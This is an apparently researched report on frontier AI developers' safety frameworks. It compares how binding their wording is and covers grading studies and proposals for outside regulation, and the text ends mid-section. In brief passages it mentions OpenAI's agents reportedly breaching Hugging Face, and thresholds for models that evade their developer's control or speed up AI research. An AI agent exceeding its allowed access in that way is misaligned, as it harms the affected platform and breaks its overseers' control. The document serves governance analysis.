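# Proposals for making frontier AI safety frameworks binding

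## What a safety framework promises and where its wording leaves room

A safety framework describes how an AI developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks cover the same dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or carry out AI research with little human direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer writes the framework, applies it to its own models and can usually rewrite it.

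Safety frameworks are typically built from conditional promises, or if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their general form as a promise that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to meet that condition. Capability X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk, such as filtering dangerous requests or protecting the model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief could use to run the model and strip out its restrictions. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can accept the same promise. Those who expect such models soon also expect the safeguards soon,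 while sceptics expect to have to do little beyond some testing.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology group. Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements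 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Legislators then took up the idea, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025 commits its signatories to write frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but if a provider of the most capable models doesn't sign, it must show by other means that it meets the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation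 and as including internal practices that go beyond the law, so those additional promises are in the document that the law probably affects least.

### One commitment, from threshold to release

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating known threats. This help is measured against what the same people could do with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were today's tools, the bar would rise every time a competitor released a more helpful model.

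Nobody can test for this ability directly. In the ideal experiment, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, novices would be given basic equipment and the model, asked to make and release a weapon, and compared with a control group. Developers use proxies instead. OpenAI starts with automated tests of whether the model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have this ability. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

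The scores go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, but the finding that a model has reached a threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The operationalization (the tests, the scores and the decision rule that settle whether a model has reached a threshold) therefore lacks a decision rule. Judgment can correct errors that a mechanical rule would miss. A model can do badly on a test because the testers prompted it poorly, or well because it had memorised similar questions, and a mechanical rule would give the wrong result in either case. But the same wording also leaves room to explain away an inconvenient result.

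If the group finds that the model has crossed the line, OpenAI must have security controls that meet its High standard. It must also have safeguards against misuse that meet the same standard before it offers the model outside the company. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, and report how well the safeguards work. The group then assesses whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An appendix gives examples of suitable measures, with the warning that they are not "a definitive checklist". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats this as the weakest part of the process. It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance.

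OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its test results and its reasons, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

Although some of these links are loose, such promises do seem to affect what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. Each developer decided for itself to take this precaution.

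### Exceptions, overrides and amendments

A developer that finds a requirement too burdensome can avoid it in three ways without violating its framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has an example of each.

An exception is a departure that the framework allows under stated conditions. OpenAI's is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer judge its model by how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities (Critical is the more dangerous level) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. Readers can dispute whether OpenAI has met these conditions, which most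 discretionary wording does not allow.

An override is a decision by leadership to go against a rule or its reviewers' recommendations. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group. If the group found the safeguards for a new model insufficient, leadership could still release it without the group changing its finding. The board committee is a check on this power, but it is inside the company.

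A developer can remove a requirement by amending its framework. OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. OpenAI removed it in version 2, saying that persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and left the subject to its other policies. Since then, no level of persuasive ability has triggered any requirement under the framework. Anthropic also rewrote its policy in 2026. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, while only eight state conditions for halting development.

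The distinction matters when drafting a remedy, because setting narrow conditions on exceptions does not stop a chief executive from overruling the reviewers, and banning overrules achieves little if the chief executive can publish a new version of the framework the same day.

### What makes a text binding

How tightly a framework binds its developer depends on whether an outsider can tell if the developer broke it, who decides, and how hard it is to change the text. The Seoul commitments make a good start on the first by stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the companies themselves assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and their approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish their reasons.

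OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the company only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, it has to apply additional safeguards during development but does not have to halt.

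Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its assessment of Astra preliminary and paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By then OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and reward.

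A partial pause with extra safeguards fits the framework's text well if Astra was only approaching Critical. If Astra had already reached Critical, the text required a halt. An outsider could not tell which duty applied, or whether OpenAI had complied, because only OpenAI could determine Astra's level and it had not yet done so. There is also no standing body to settle the question. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, and no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their frameworks.

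OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 2 had announced an update before any model reached Critical, which partly explains the timing. The changes OpenAI described also made the rules stricter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Still, a developer that is free to tighten its rules when a model nears a threshold is equally free to loosen them then, unless the text makes loosening slower or harder.

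A framework can do well on all three questions without being enforceable in court. A developer could publish an exact pass mark, give an outside body the final decision on exceptions and delay every amendment by three months, even if no law held it to these commitments. If it then broke one, its staff, customers and competitors would know, and its reputation and their trust in it would suffer. That may not be enough to make a developer keep even a clear promise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly.

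A framework can also have legal force and still require very little. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and it lists subjects that the framework has to address. But the duty to comply covers only what the framework says, so a company that has promised only to think about safeguards can comply by thinking about them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI over a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by the company's agents, one of 80 incidents that the attorney general cites. A suit over incidents does not necessarily test whether the company followed its framework.

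### An invented clause with every exit open

The following clause is invented and deliberately weaker than the OpenAI provisions above, though several of its phrases closely resemble wording in real frameworks.

> If we determine that a model may significantly assist biological weapons development, we will consider appropriate safeguards before deployment. Leadership may approve exceptions. We may update this policy as needed.

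It reads like a commitment. Taken phrase by phrase, it has at least eight points at which the developer can escape.

| Wording | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|
| "If we determine" | There is no duty to test and no deadline for a finding. A developer that makes no determination owes nothing. |
| "may significantly assist" | The clause has no baseline (a search engine, or last year's models?), no type of user and no score that counts as significant. |
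| "biological weapons development" | The developer decides whether copying a known pathogen counts or only designing a new one, and whether help with a single step is enough. |
| "we will consider" | The duty is to deliberate. The developer can consider a safeguard and reject it. |
| "appropriate safeguards" | The developer picks the measures and decides how well they have to work. |
| "before deployment" | Nothing applies during training or internal use, when a thief could already take the weights. A limited trial with customers may or may not count as deployment. |
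| "Leadership may approve exceptions" | The sentence has no grounds, time limit, record or second signature. Without stated conditions it is really a power to override. |
| "We may update this policy as needed" | The developer owes no notice and no reasons, and can apply the new text to a model already under test. |

Suppose that a week before a launch, a developer's tests suggest that its new model can talk a biology student through a difficult laboratory step. The company could still release the model on schedule and truthfully say that it had followed its framework. It could order more tests and make no determination until after the launch. It could decide that the help is real but not significant, given what textbooks contain. It could conclude that its existing filter is an appropriate safeguard. If a reviewer objected, leadership could approve an exception, or the company could update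 the policy to avoid the embarrassment of an exception.

Fixing a single phrase would not help much. If "implement" replaced "consider", the developer would have to adopt some safeguard, but it could still choose which one and how strong to make it. If the threshold were also precise, an outsider could tell when the duty applied, but leadership could still waive it for any reason or none. Even if the first two sentences were fixed completely, the third would still allow the developer to delete them.

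## Who has proposed tighter texts, and how they judged the existing ones

Most people who want tighter frameworks started by judging whole documents rather than single phrases. Their work ranges from grading criteria to a plan for federal regulation, and they disagree about how much freedom developers should keep.

### Criteria for judging a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives governments, researchers and civil society a way to grade companies' frameworks. In September 2024, when it appeared, only four companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer.

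Graders using the rubric give a framework a mark from A to F on each of seven criteria, guided by 21 more specific questions, called indicators. Two of the criteria, with seven indicators in total, cover effectiveness, meaning whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. The other 14 indicators cover whether the company will follow the framework and whether outsiders could tell, so they bear most directly on how binding it is.

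Nine of those 14 are about adherence. Graders ask how difficult the promises are to keep, whether the company has the skills, and whether it has set aside enough time, money and staff. Even a strictly worded promise can score badly if it depends on safety techniques that nobody has invented yet. Graders also look at who is responsible for carrying out the framework, what incentives they have to comply, whether the company monitors compliance, and who oversees the work (ideally someone who isn't doing it). They also check whether the staff who carry out the framework can get the resources they need and have enough autonomy to resist interference, for example from the product team.

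The remaining five indicators are about assurance. Commitments should be clear, precise and consistent. They should be complete enough, down to the pass marks for tests, that a third party could implement the framework independently. The company should explain its main choices. Independent experts should review the text whenever the company drafts or changes it, and third parties should regularly audit how the company carries it out. The invented clause on biological weapons would clearly fail on completeness.

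Alaga and colleagues suggest grading frameworks through a survey, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and can then revise their grades) or an audit with access to confidential information. They advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else would not deserve praise, since its developer would be faithfully following rules that don't work. They did not grade any real frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* also contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade would learn what to improve but not how to improve it.

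### How the published frameworks scored

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, replaced the broad criteria with a checklist of 65 weighted criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, later revised) used it to assess twelve frameworks. The criteria adapt established practice from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them (how much risk is acceptable, and which measurements would show it), treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks).

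The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, making 780 judgments. For each one, they published the score, the passages it rests on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, totalling more than 100,000 words across all the judgments. A bare mention of a practice scores 10%, a structured approach with important gaps scores 50%, and only an exemplary provision scores 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them for consistency.

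The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is broader but less detailed. It grades nine companies in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts assigned the grades, and each member decided how much weight to give the various indicators. For the frameworks domain, the institute took its indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so any agreement between the two assessments is only partly independent confirmation.

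The table below lists the results for eight signatories of the Seoul commitments, but the median and the composite in the last two rows cover all twelve companies in SaferAI's study.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Future of Life Institute: frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | B- |
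| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | D |
| Median company | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | |
| Composite of best provisions | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | |

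The lowest overall score was 8%, for the Canadian developer Cohere, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a field this young, since the industries they compare it with have had decades of practice. A score of 18% measures how far a company is from that benchmark, but it doesn't measure how likely the company's models are to cause harm. The researchers also found vague wording at key decision points, few firm commitments to audits, and some revisions that weakened promises without a clear justification.

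SaferAI and the institute's panel both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, and AI Lab Watch's scorecard puts those two much further apart, with 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. The ratings differ mainly because SaferAI gave credit only for what a framework commits the company to, while the other two also looked at what companies do. The institute's panel gave a D- to two Chinese developers without frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. It gave a D to xAI, which has published a framework.

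The panel criticized the texts mostly over thresholds and authority. Thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public has little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and xAI's framework has no defined decision-making authority. The panel was also troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

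Future of Life Institute accordingly recommended different repairs for each developer:

- Anthropic should restore its commitment to pause and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.
- OpenAI should take away its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It should also make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.
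- Google DeepMind should settle who has the authority to decide, appoint an executive risk officer and accept an independent audit.
- Meta should make its thresholds measurable and set up audits of its framework.
- xAI should tie its thresholds to binding safeguards and to deployment decisions.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its advice to OpenAI predates the company's August announcement that it would rewrite its framework.

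### What the best existing provisions add up to

Stelling and colleagues calculated the 54% in SaferAI's results by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies earned on each of the 65 criteria and combining those scores using the study's usual weights. They call the result the "peer ceiling". It includes, for example, Anthropic's 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42's 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers. The median company scored 0% on both. The peer ceiling is three times the median overall score and 20 points above Anthropic's.

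This is decent evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks. A developer that calls a clause impractical or premature has to explain why a competitor has already published something like it. The evidence is strongest for governance, where the composite reaches 75% and the median company only 20%. Companies can borrow risk committees and audit functions from banking or nuclear power, but most haven't. On risk analysis and evaluation, even the composite reaches only 39%, which may mean that good methods for setting and measuring an acceptable level of risk don't exist yet. So clauses about who decides and who checks look easier to tighten now than clauses about what a model must score on a test.

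The composite can't show that any single company could adopt all of these provisions. The burdens may add up, and an arrangement that suits one company may not suit another. It also can't show that the companies with the best provisions follow them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from outside the five companies that the researchers regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company that is further from building a dangerous model can promise more, because it is less likely to have to keep those promises soon. Taking the highest of twelve scores also favors any that the graders set too generously, so the true ceiling is probably somewhat lower than 54%, which is itself well short of the benchmark.

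Some of the study's other limits affect every score. The researchers graded only documents, so a company can score well with a detailed text it ignores, and a careful company with a thin text scores badly. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also mostly cover whether a provision exists, not whether it is well designed, so a company could earn full marks for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring also takes judgment, though readers can check the published reasoning. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

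The study's scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the study's figures mainly show how the 2025 texts compared.

### From criticism to wording

A developer that accepted all of this criticism would still have to draft the wording. SaferAI's suggested improvements help with individual provisions, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a complete text. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, last updated it on 18 November 2025 and released it into the public domain, so any company may copy it.

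The draft mainly follows the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, with additions from California's SB 53 and from METR's own comparison of existing frameworks. A key at the front labels the passages by origin. One label marks what the Code or the AI Act specifically lists as the contents of a framework. Another marks passages that answer the Code's general requirement for a high-level description of how the developer assesses and reduces risk. A third marks passages based on SB 53, and a fourth marks everything not directly derived from these sources, such as example methods and best practices. A company's lawyers can use the key to see what they could cut, and outsiders can use it to see which of the company's promises go beyond the explicit rules.

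The labels do not cleanly separate law from good practice, so a signatory that removed every passage labelled as additional could still fall short of the Code. METR interprets the Code's general requirement as obliging a company to describe how it will meet five of the Code's other commitments. The Code also commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice.

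Much of the draft ties duties to events that an auditor could check. The hypothetical developer runs lighter tests at set points in training, including each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and before it gives more of its own teams access to the model. It carries out a full assessment before release and then, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The previous version, from August 2025, also contained a sample threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A reader could check this more easily than "may significantly assist", although the developer would still have to specify which challenges count.

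METR states that its draft text is not state of the art, would not reduce risks to acceptable levels and is not what METR would recommend if there were no regulation to satisfy. It also doesn't claim that its numbers are right. The draft is good evidence that a company could write far more specific commitments than most have, though it provides no evidence that these commitments would be enough.

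### Standards that developers do not set

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a federal regime in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026. Developers would still write and publish their own frameworks, but a regulator would set the minimum that each framework had to meet. ARI objects that existing state laws require a framework without guaranteeing that it is adequate.

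The regime would cover companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in a training run). Their frameworks would have to address five risks: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each risk, the developer would state how it tests and why the tests are sufficient, which model behaviours or test results require it to respond, and when it will notify the federal authorities. The framework would also have to set conditions for stopping. If there were a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved.

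Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually help check compliance, but ARI would never let them judge whether a framework is good enough. GovAI's researchers had reached much the same view two years earlier. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* concludes that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately decide whether a framework is adequate, with input from academia and civil society.

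The regulator would revise its standards on a fixed cycle. It could relax technical rules as safety research advances, but the public's margin of safety could never be smaller than in the previous cycle. Senior officials could order a temporary halt in response to dangers that the standards failed to anticipate, but the halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

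One argument for this is that the federal government already intervenes without published standards, and developers would at least know a published minimum in advance. ARI complains that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

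The regime faces serious objections, though. ARI concedes that developers have the deepest expertise, so the regulator would have to hire scarce experts and still depend on companies for much of its information. A floor that can only rise also makes mistakes hard to undo. Loosening an overly strict rule would require proof that the margin of safety had not shrunk, and no company in SaferAI's study scored even 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. Companies might also avoid demonstrating stronger safeguards, since doing so can prompt stricter rules in the next cycle. But those rules would bind their competitors too, which a cautious developer might welcome.

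### Internal learning or outside accountability

Much of the disagreement stems from different views of what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish two functions. One is to help a company learn, by recording its current approach while leaving it free to change as it finds out more. For that purpose, discretionary wording and deferred decisions may be appropriate, and rigid commitments could even distort how staff assess risk. The other is to let outsiders hold the company to account, in which case discretionary wording and deferred decisions are defects because they leave regulators and the public with nothing firm to check.

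The researchers conclude that current frameworks suit learning better than accountability, and they decline to say which should come first. Their scoring leans toward accountability, though, because it rewards firm wording and public detail. A framework that served its own staff very well could still score badly. Alaga and colleagues want frameworks to serve both functions. They describe them as "living documents" that companies should keep revising, but would have outsiders judge them. The institute's panel and ARI put accountability first.

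In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published extensive reasons for doing so. SaferAI's researchers cite this as an example of how a company can change its framework transparently, but a reviewer on the institute's panel judged that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If the federal minimum proposed by ARI had been in force and included a pause rule, Anthropic could not have made the change, however good its reasons.

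SB 53 already allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that used its framework partly to try out ideas now has a financial reason to publish fewer of them. ARI proposes moving much of the learning to the regulator, so that what developers and examiners discover informs the next standards. That only works if the regulator learns about as fast as the models improve. ARI is not sure that it would, and included the emergency power partly because setting standards might be too slow.

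## Defined terms and words of obligation

Rewording is the easiest way to tighten a framework, because a developer can replace "may" with "will" without setting up an outside body or inventing a new test. In a single commitment, a drafter can choose the verb and specify who must act, the deadline, the quantity, and whether the duty depends on facts or on the developer's own finding.

### What a drafter can fix

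"Will" and "must" create a duty, "may" gives permission, and "aim to" or "plan to" expresses an intention. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the decision to pause, which is probably the most burdensome commitment in them.

Statements in the present tense are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* consists mostly of such statements ("OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations"), and the company describes the document as a record of its current processes. Since SB 53 obliges OpenAI to comply with the document, a court might read such a sentence as a promise, but OpenAI could reply that it had only described what it was doing at the time. Statements outside a framework have the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve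 tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The announcement is precise, but OpenAI could stop the monitoring next month without breaking a promise.

A passive verb can leave out who must act. In the framework in force since 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) "will only proceed" with a model if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". "Will" is firm, but the sentence doesn't specify who must make the determination. Amazon's framework is better on this point because it specifies that the team that runs the tests "will report" any result above a threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

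How firmly a deadline binds a company depends on the verb it goes with. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it planned to update its draft framework within three months. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the update took six, but a company that only "plans" to do something hasn't promised to do it. A deadline can also apply to deciding whether to act, rather than to acting. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its risk report on each of its most capable models, and it lists three circumstances in which it will consider an update unnecessary.

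xAI may shut down a system "if we determine" that leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk. As with the invented clause on biological weapons, this condition is never met if the company never investigates. Without "we determine", the condition would depend on the facts, and an outsider could show that it was met by later proving that the system had been dangerous. But a company could then break a firm rule without knowing it.

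Drafters often compromise by asking what a reasonable company would have concluded from the evidence it had. OpenAI already uses this standard in one place. For models under the EU's AI Act, it will update its risk report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. A drafter can also set a deadline for the company to make a finding, so that missing the deadline is itself a breach.

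### Closed definitions, examples and numerical floors

A closed definition covers only what it lists. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk this way, and xAI (2025) quoted the definition in full in its December 2025 framework. The harm must come from an incident in which a model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. If a model helped someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, the incident would fall outside the definition no matter how many people died.

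A list of examples introduced by "such as" or "including" lets the developer decide what else belongs. With a numerical floor, every harm above the floor counts, and smaller harms are left to judgment.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a minimum scope for systemic risk. Its definition "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

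Because the definition gives a number, nobody at OpenAI can claim that a nerve gas attack that kills 60 people is too small to count. The number applies to a "single incident", so if a poisoner used the model in twelve separate attacks and killed five people each time, no attack would reach it. OpenAI could still treat the poisonings as severe harm because the definition says "includes", but it wouldn't have to.

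OpenAI's sentence counts only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and maimed 200 would reach California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that "systemic" risks include catastrophic risks as California defines them, though a reader has to combine the two passages to see this.

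The meaning of "materially contribute" is much less settled. Suppose that an attacker who killed 60 people with a toxin had asked a model to translate a laboratory manual, explain why a batch had failed and suggest a place to release the toxin. If "materially" means that the attack would have failed without the model, the translation probably doesn't count, since the attacker could have used another translator, but the advice on the failed batch might. If it means that the model made the attack noticeably easier, all three answers might count. The company could also accept that the contribution was material but deny that the risk was "foreseeable and material" beforehand, because the definition sets no probability threshold.

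A drafter could narrow the phrase by naming a baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses to assess help to novices.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be severe only under the newer document. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, but anyone holding it to a promise about severe harm has to check which document the promise comes from.

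### How xAI and Google DeepMind changed their wording

Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI published a draft with four steps it would take if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm (xAI, 2025). The August version kept the steps but changed the verbs (xAI, 2025). The December version has the August wording, and the June 2026 version restores a little of what xAI had removed.

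| Step | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell law enforcement | "would immediately notify and cooperate" | "may notify and cooperate", if xAI determines that this is warranted | xAI "will" send the authorities a report on any incident that the law requires it to report |
| Cut off the accounts involved | "would take steps" | "may take steps" | "may take steps" |
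| Shut the system down temporarily | "would" | "may" | "may" |
| Review the event afterwards | "would perform a post-mortem" | "may perform a post-mortem" | "may perform a post-mortem", though xAI "will investigate" causes and effects |

xAI did weaken its wording, but by less than the change from "would" to "may" suggests. The February text was a draft for future models, so xAI did not withdraw a promise already in force. The draft also hedged its list with "potentially" and already used "may" for what xAI would publish. The clearest changes are that xAI removed "immediately" and added the condition that it must first find a report to the police warranted. It also dropped a plain statement that it "will" have outside teams attack its safeguards to test them.

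Not every change loosened the framework. In February xAI wrote that it "will allow" some vetted users to get answers to dangerous requests, and in August that it "may selectively allow" this. "May" weakens a duty, but in an exception to a restriction it makes the company less committed to being permissive. In the same sentence, xAI added large enterprise customers to its examples of trusted users. The August text also set two pass marks for release, where the draft had placeholders with suggested values.

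The June 2026 version of xAI's framework drops more definitions than verbs of obligation. The 2025 texts defined a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and from December they used California's figures instead. The current text gives no figure for deaths or damage. It also omits the two pass marks, as well as the official lists of pathogens and chemicals that the 2025 texts used to identify restricted topics. In 2025, a request triggered heightened safeguards if it posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of mass violence. Now the user's prompt has to "demonstrate intent", which a careful attacker would avoid. The new text also refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without setting out any tiers. That sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which does set out the tiers.

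Google DeepMind changed the baseline for one of its Critical Capability Levels, its name for capability thresholds. This level concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, a model reached the level when progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", according to Stelling and colleagues. Version 3.0, from September 2025, uses "historical rates" for the comparison.

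The old wording was loose, because "e.g." made a doubling only an example, and a company could argue either way about a 1.8-fold increase. But it had a fixed baseline. Suppose that progress ran at a steady pace of 1 from 2020 to 2024, then at 1.5 in 2025, 2 in 2026 and 2.5 in 2027. The pace in 2027 is 2.5 times the 2020–2024 rate, but only about 1.7 times the average of the three preceding years, which is also a historical rate but rises as progress speeds up.

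Google DeepMind may have wanted to avoid false precision, since there is no agreed unit for AI progress. But a fixed baseline is possible. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for self-improvement at achieving a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It changed a promise that the company "will" update its safety case (a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe) to a statement that it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind (2025) described its new definitions as sharper, and they may well have focused staff on the most serious threats, but they give outsiders less to check.

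### The sample clause and a hard case

The invented clause on biological weapons began, "If we determine that a model may significantly assist biological weapons development, we will consider appropriate safeguards before deployment." A stricter version could read as follows.

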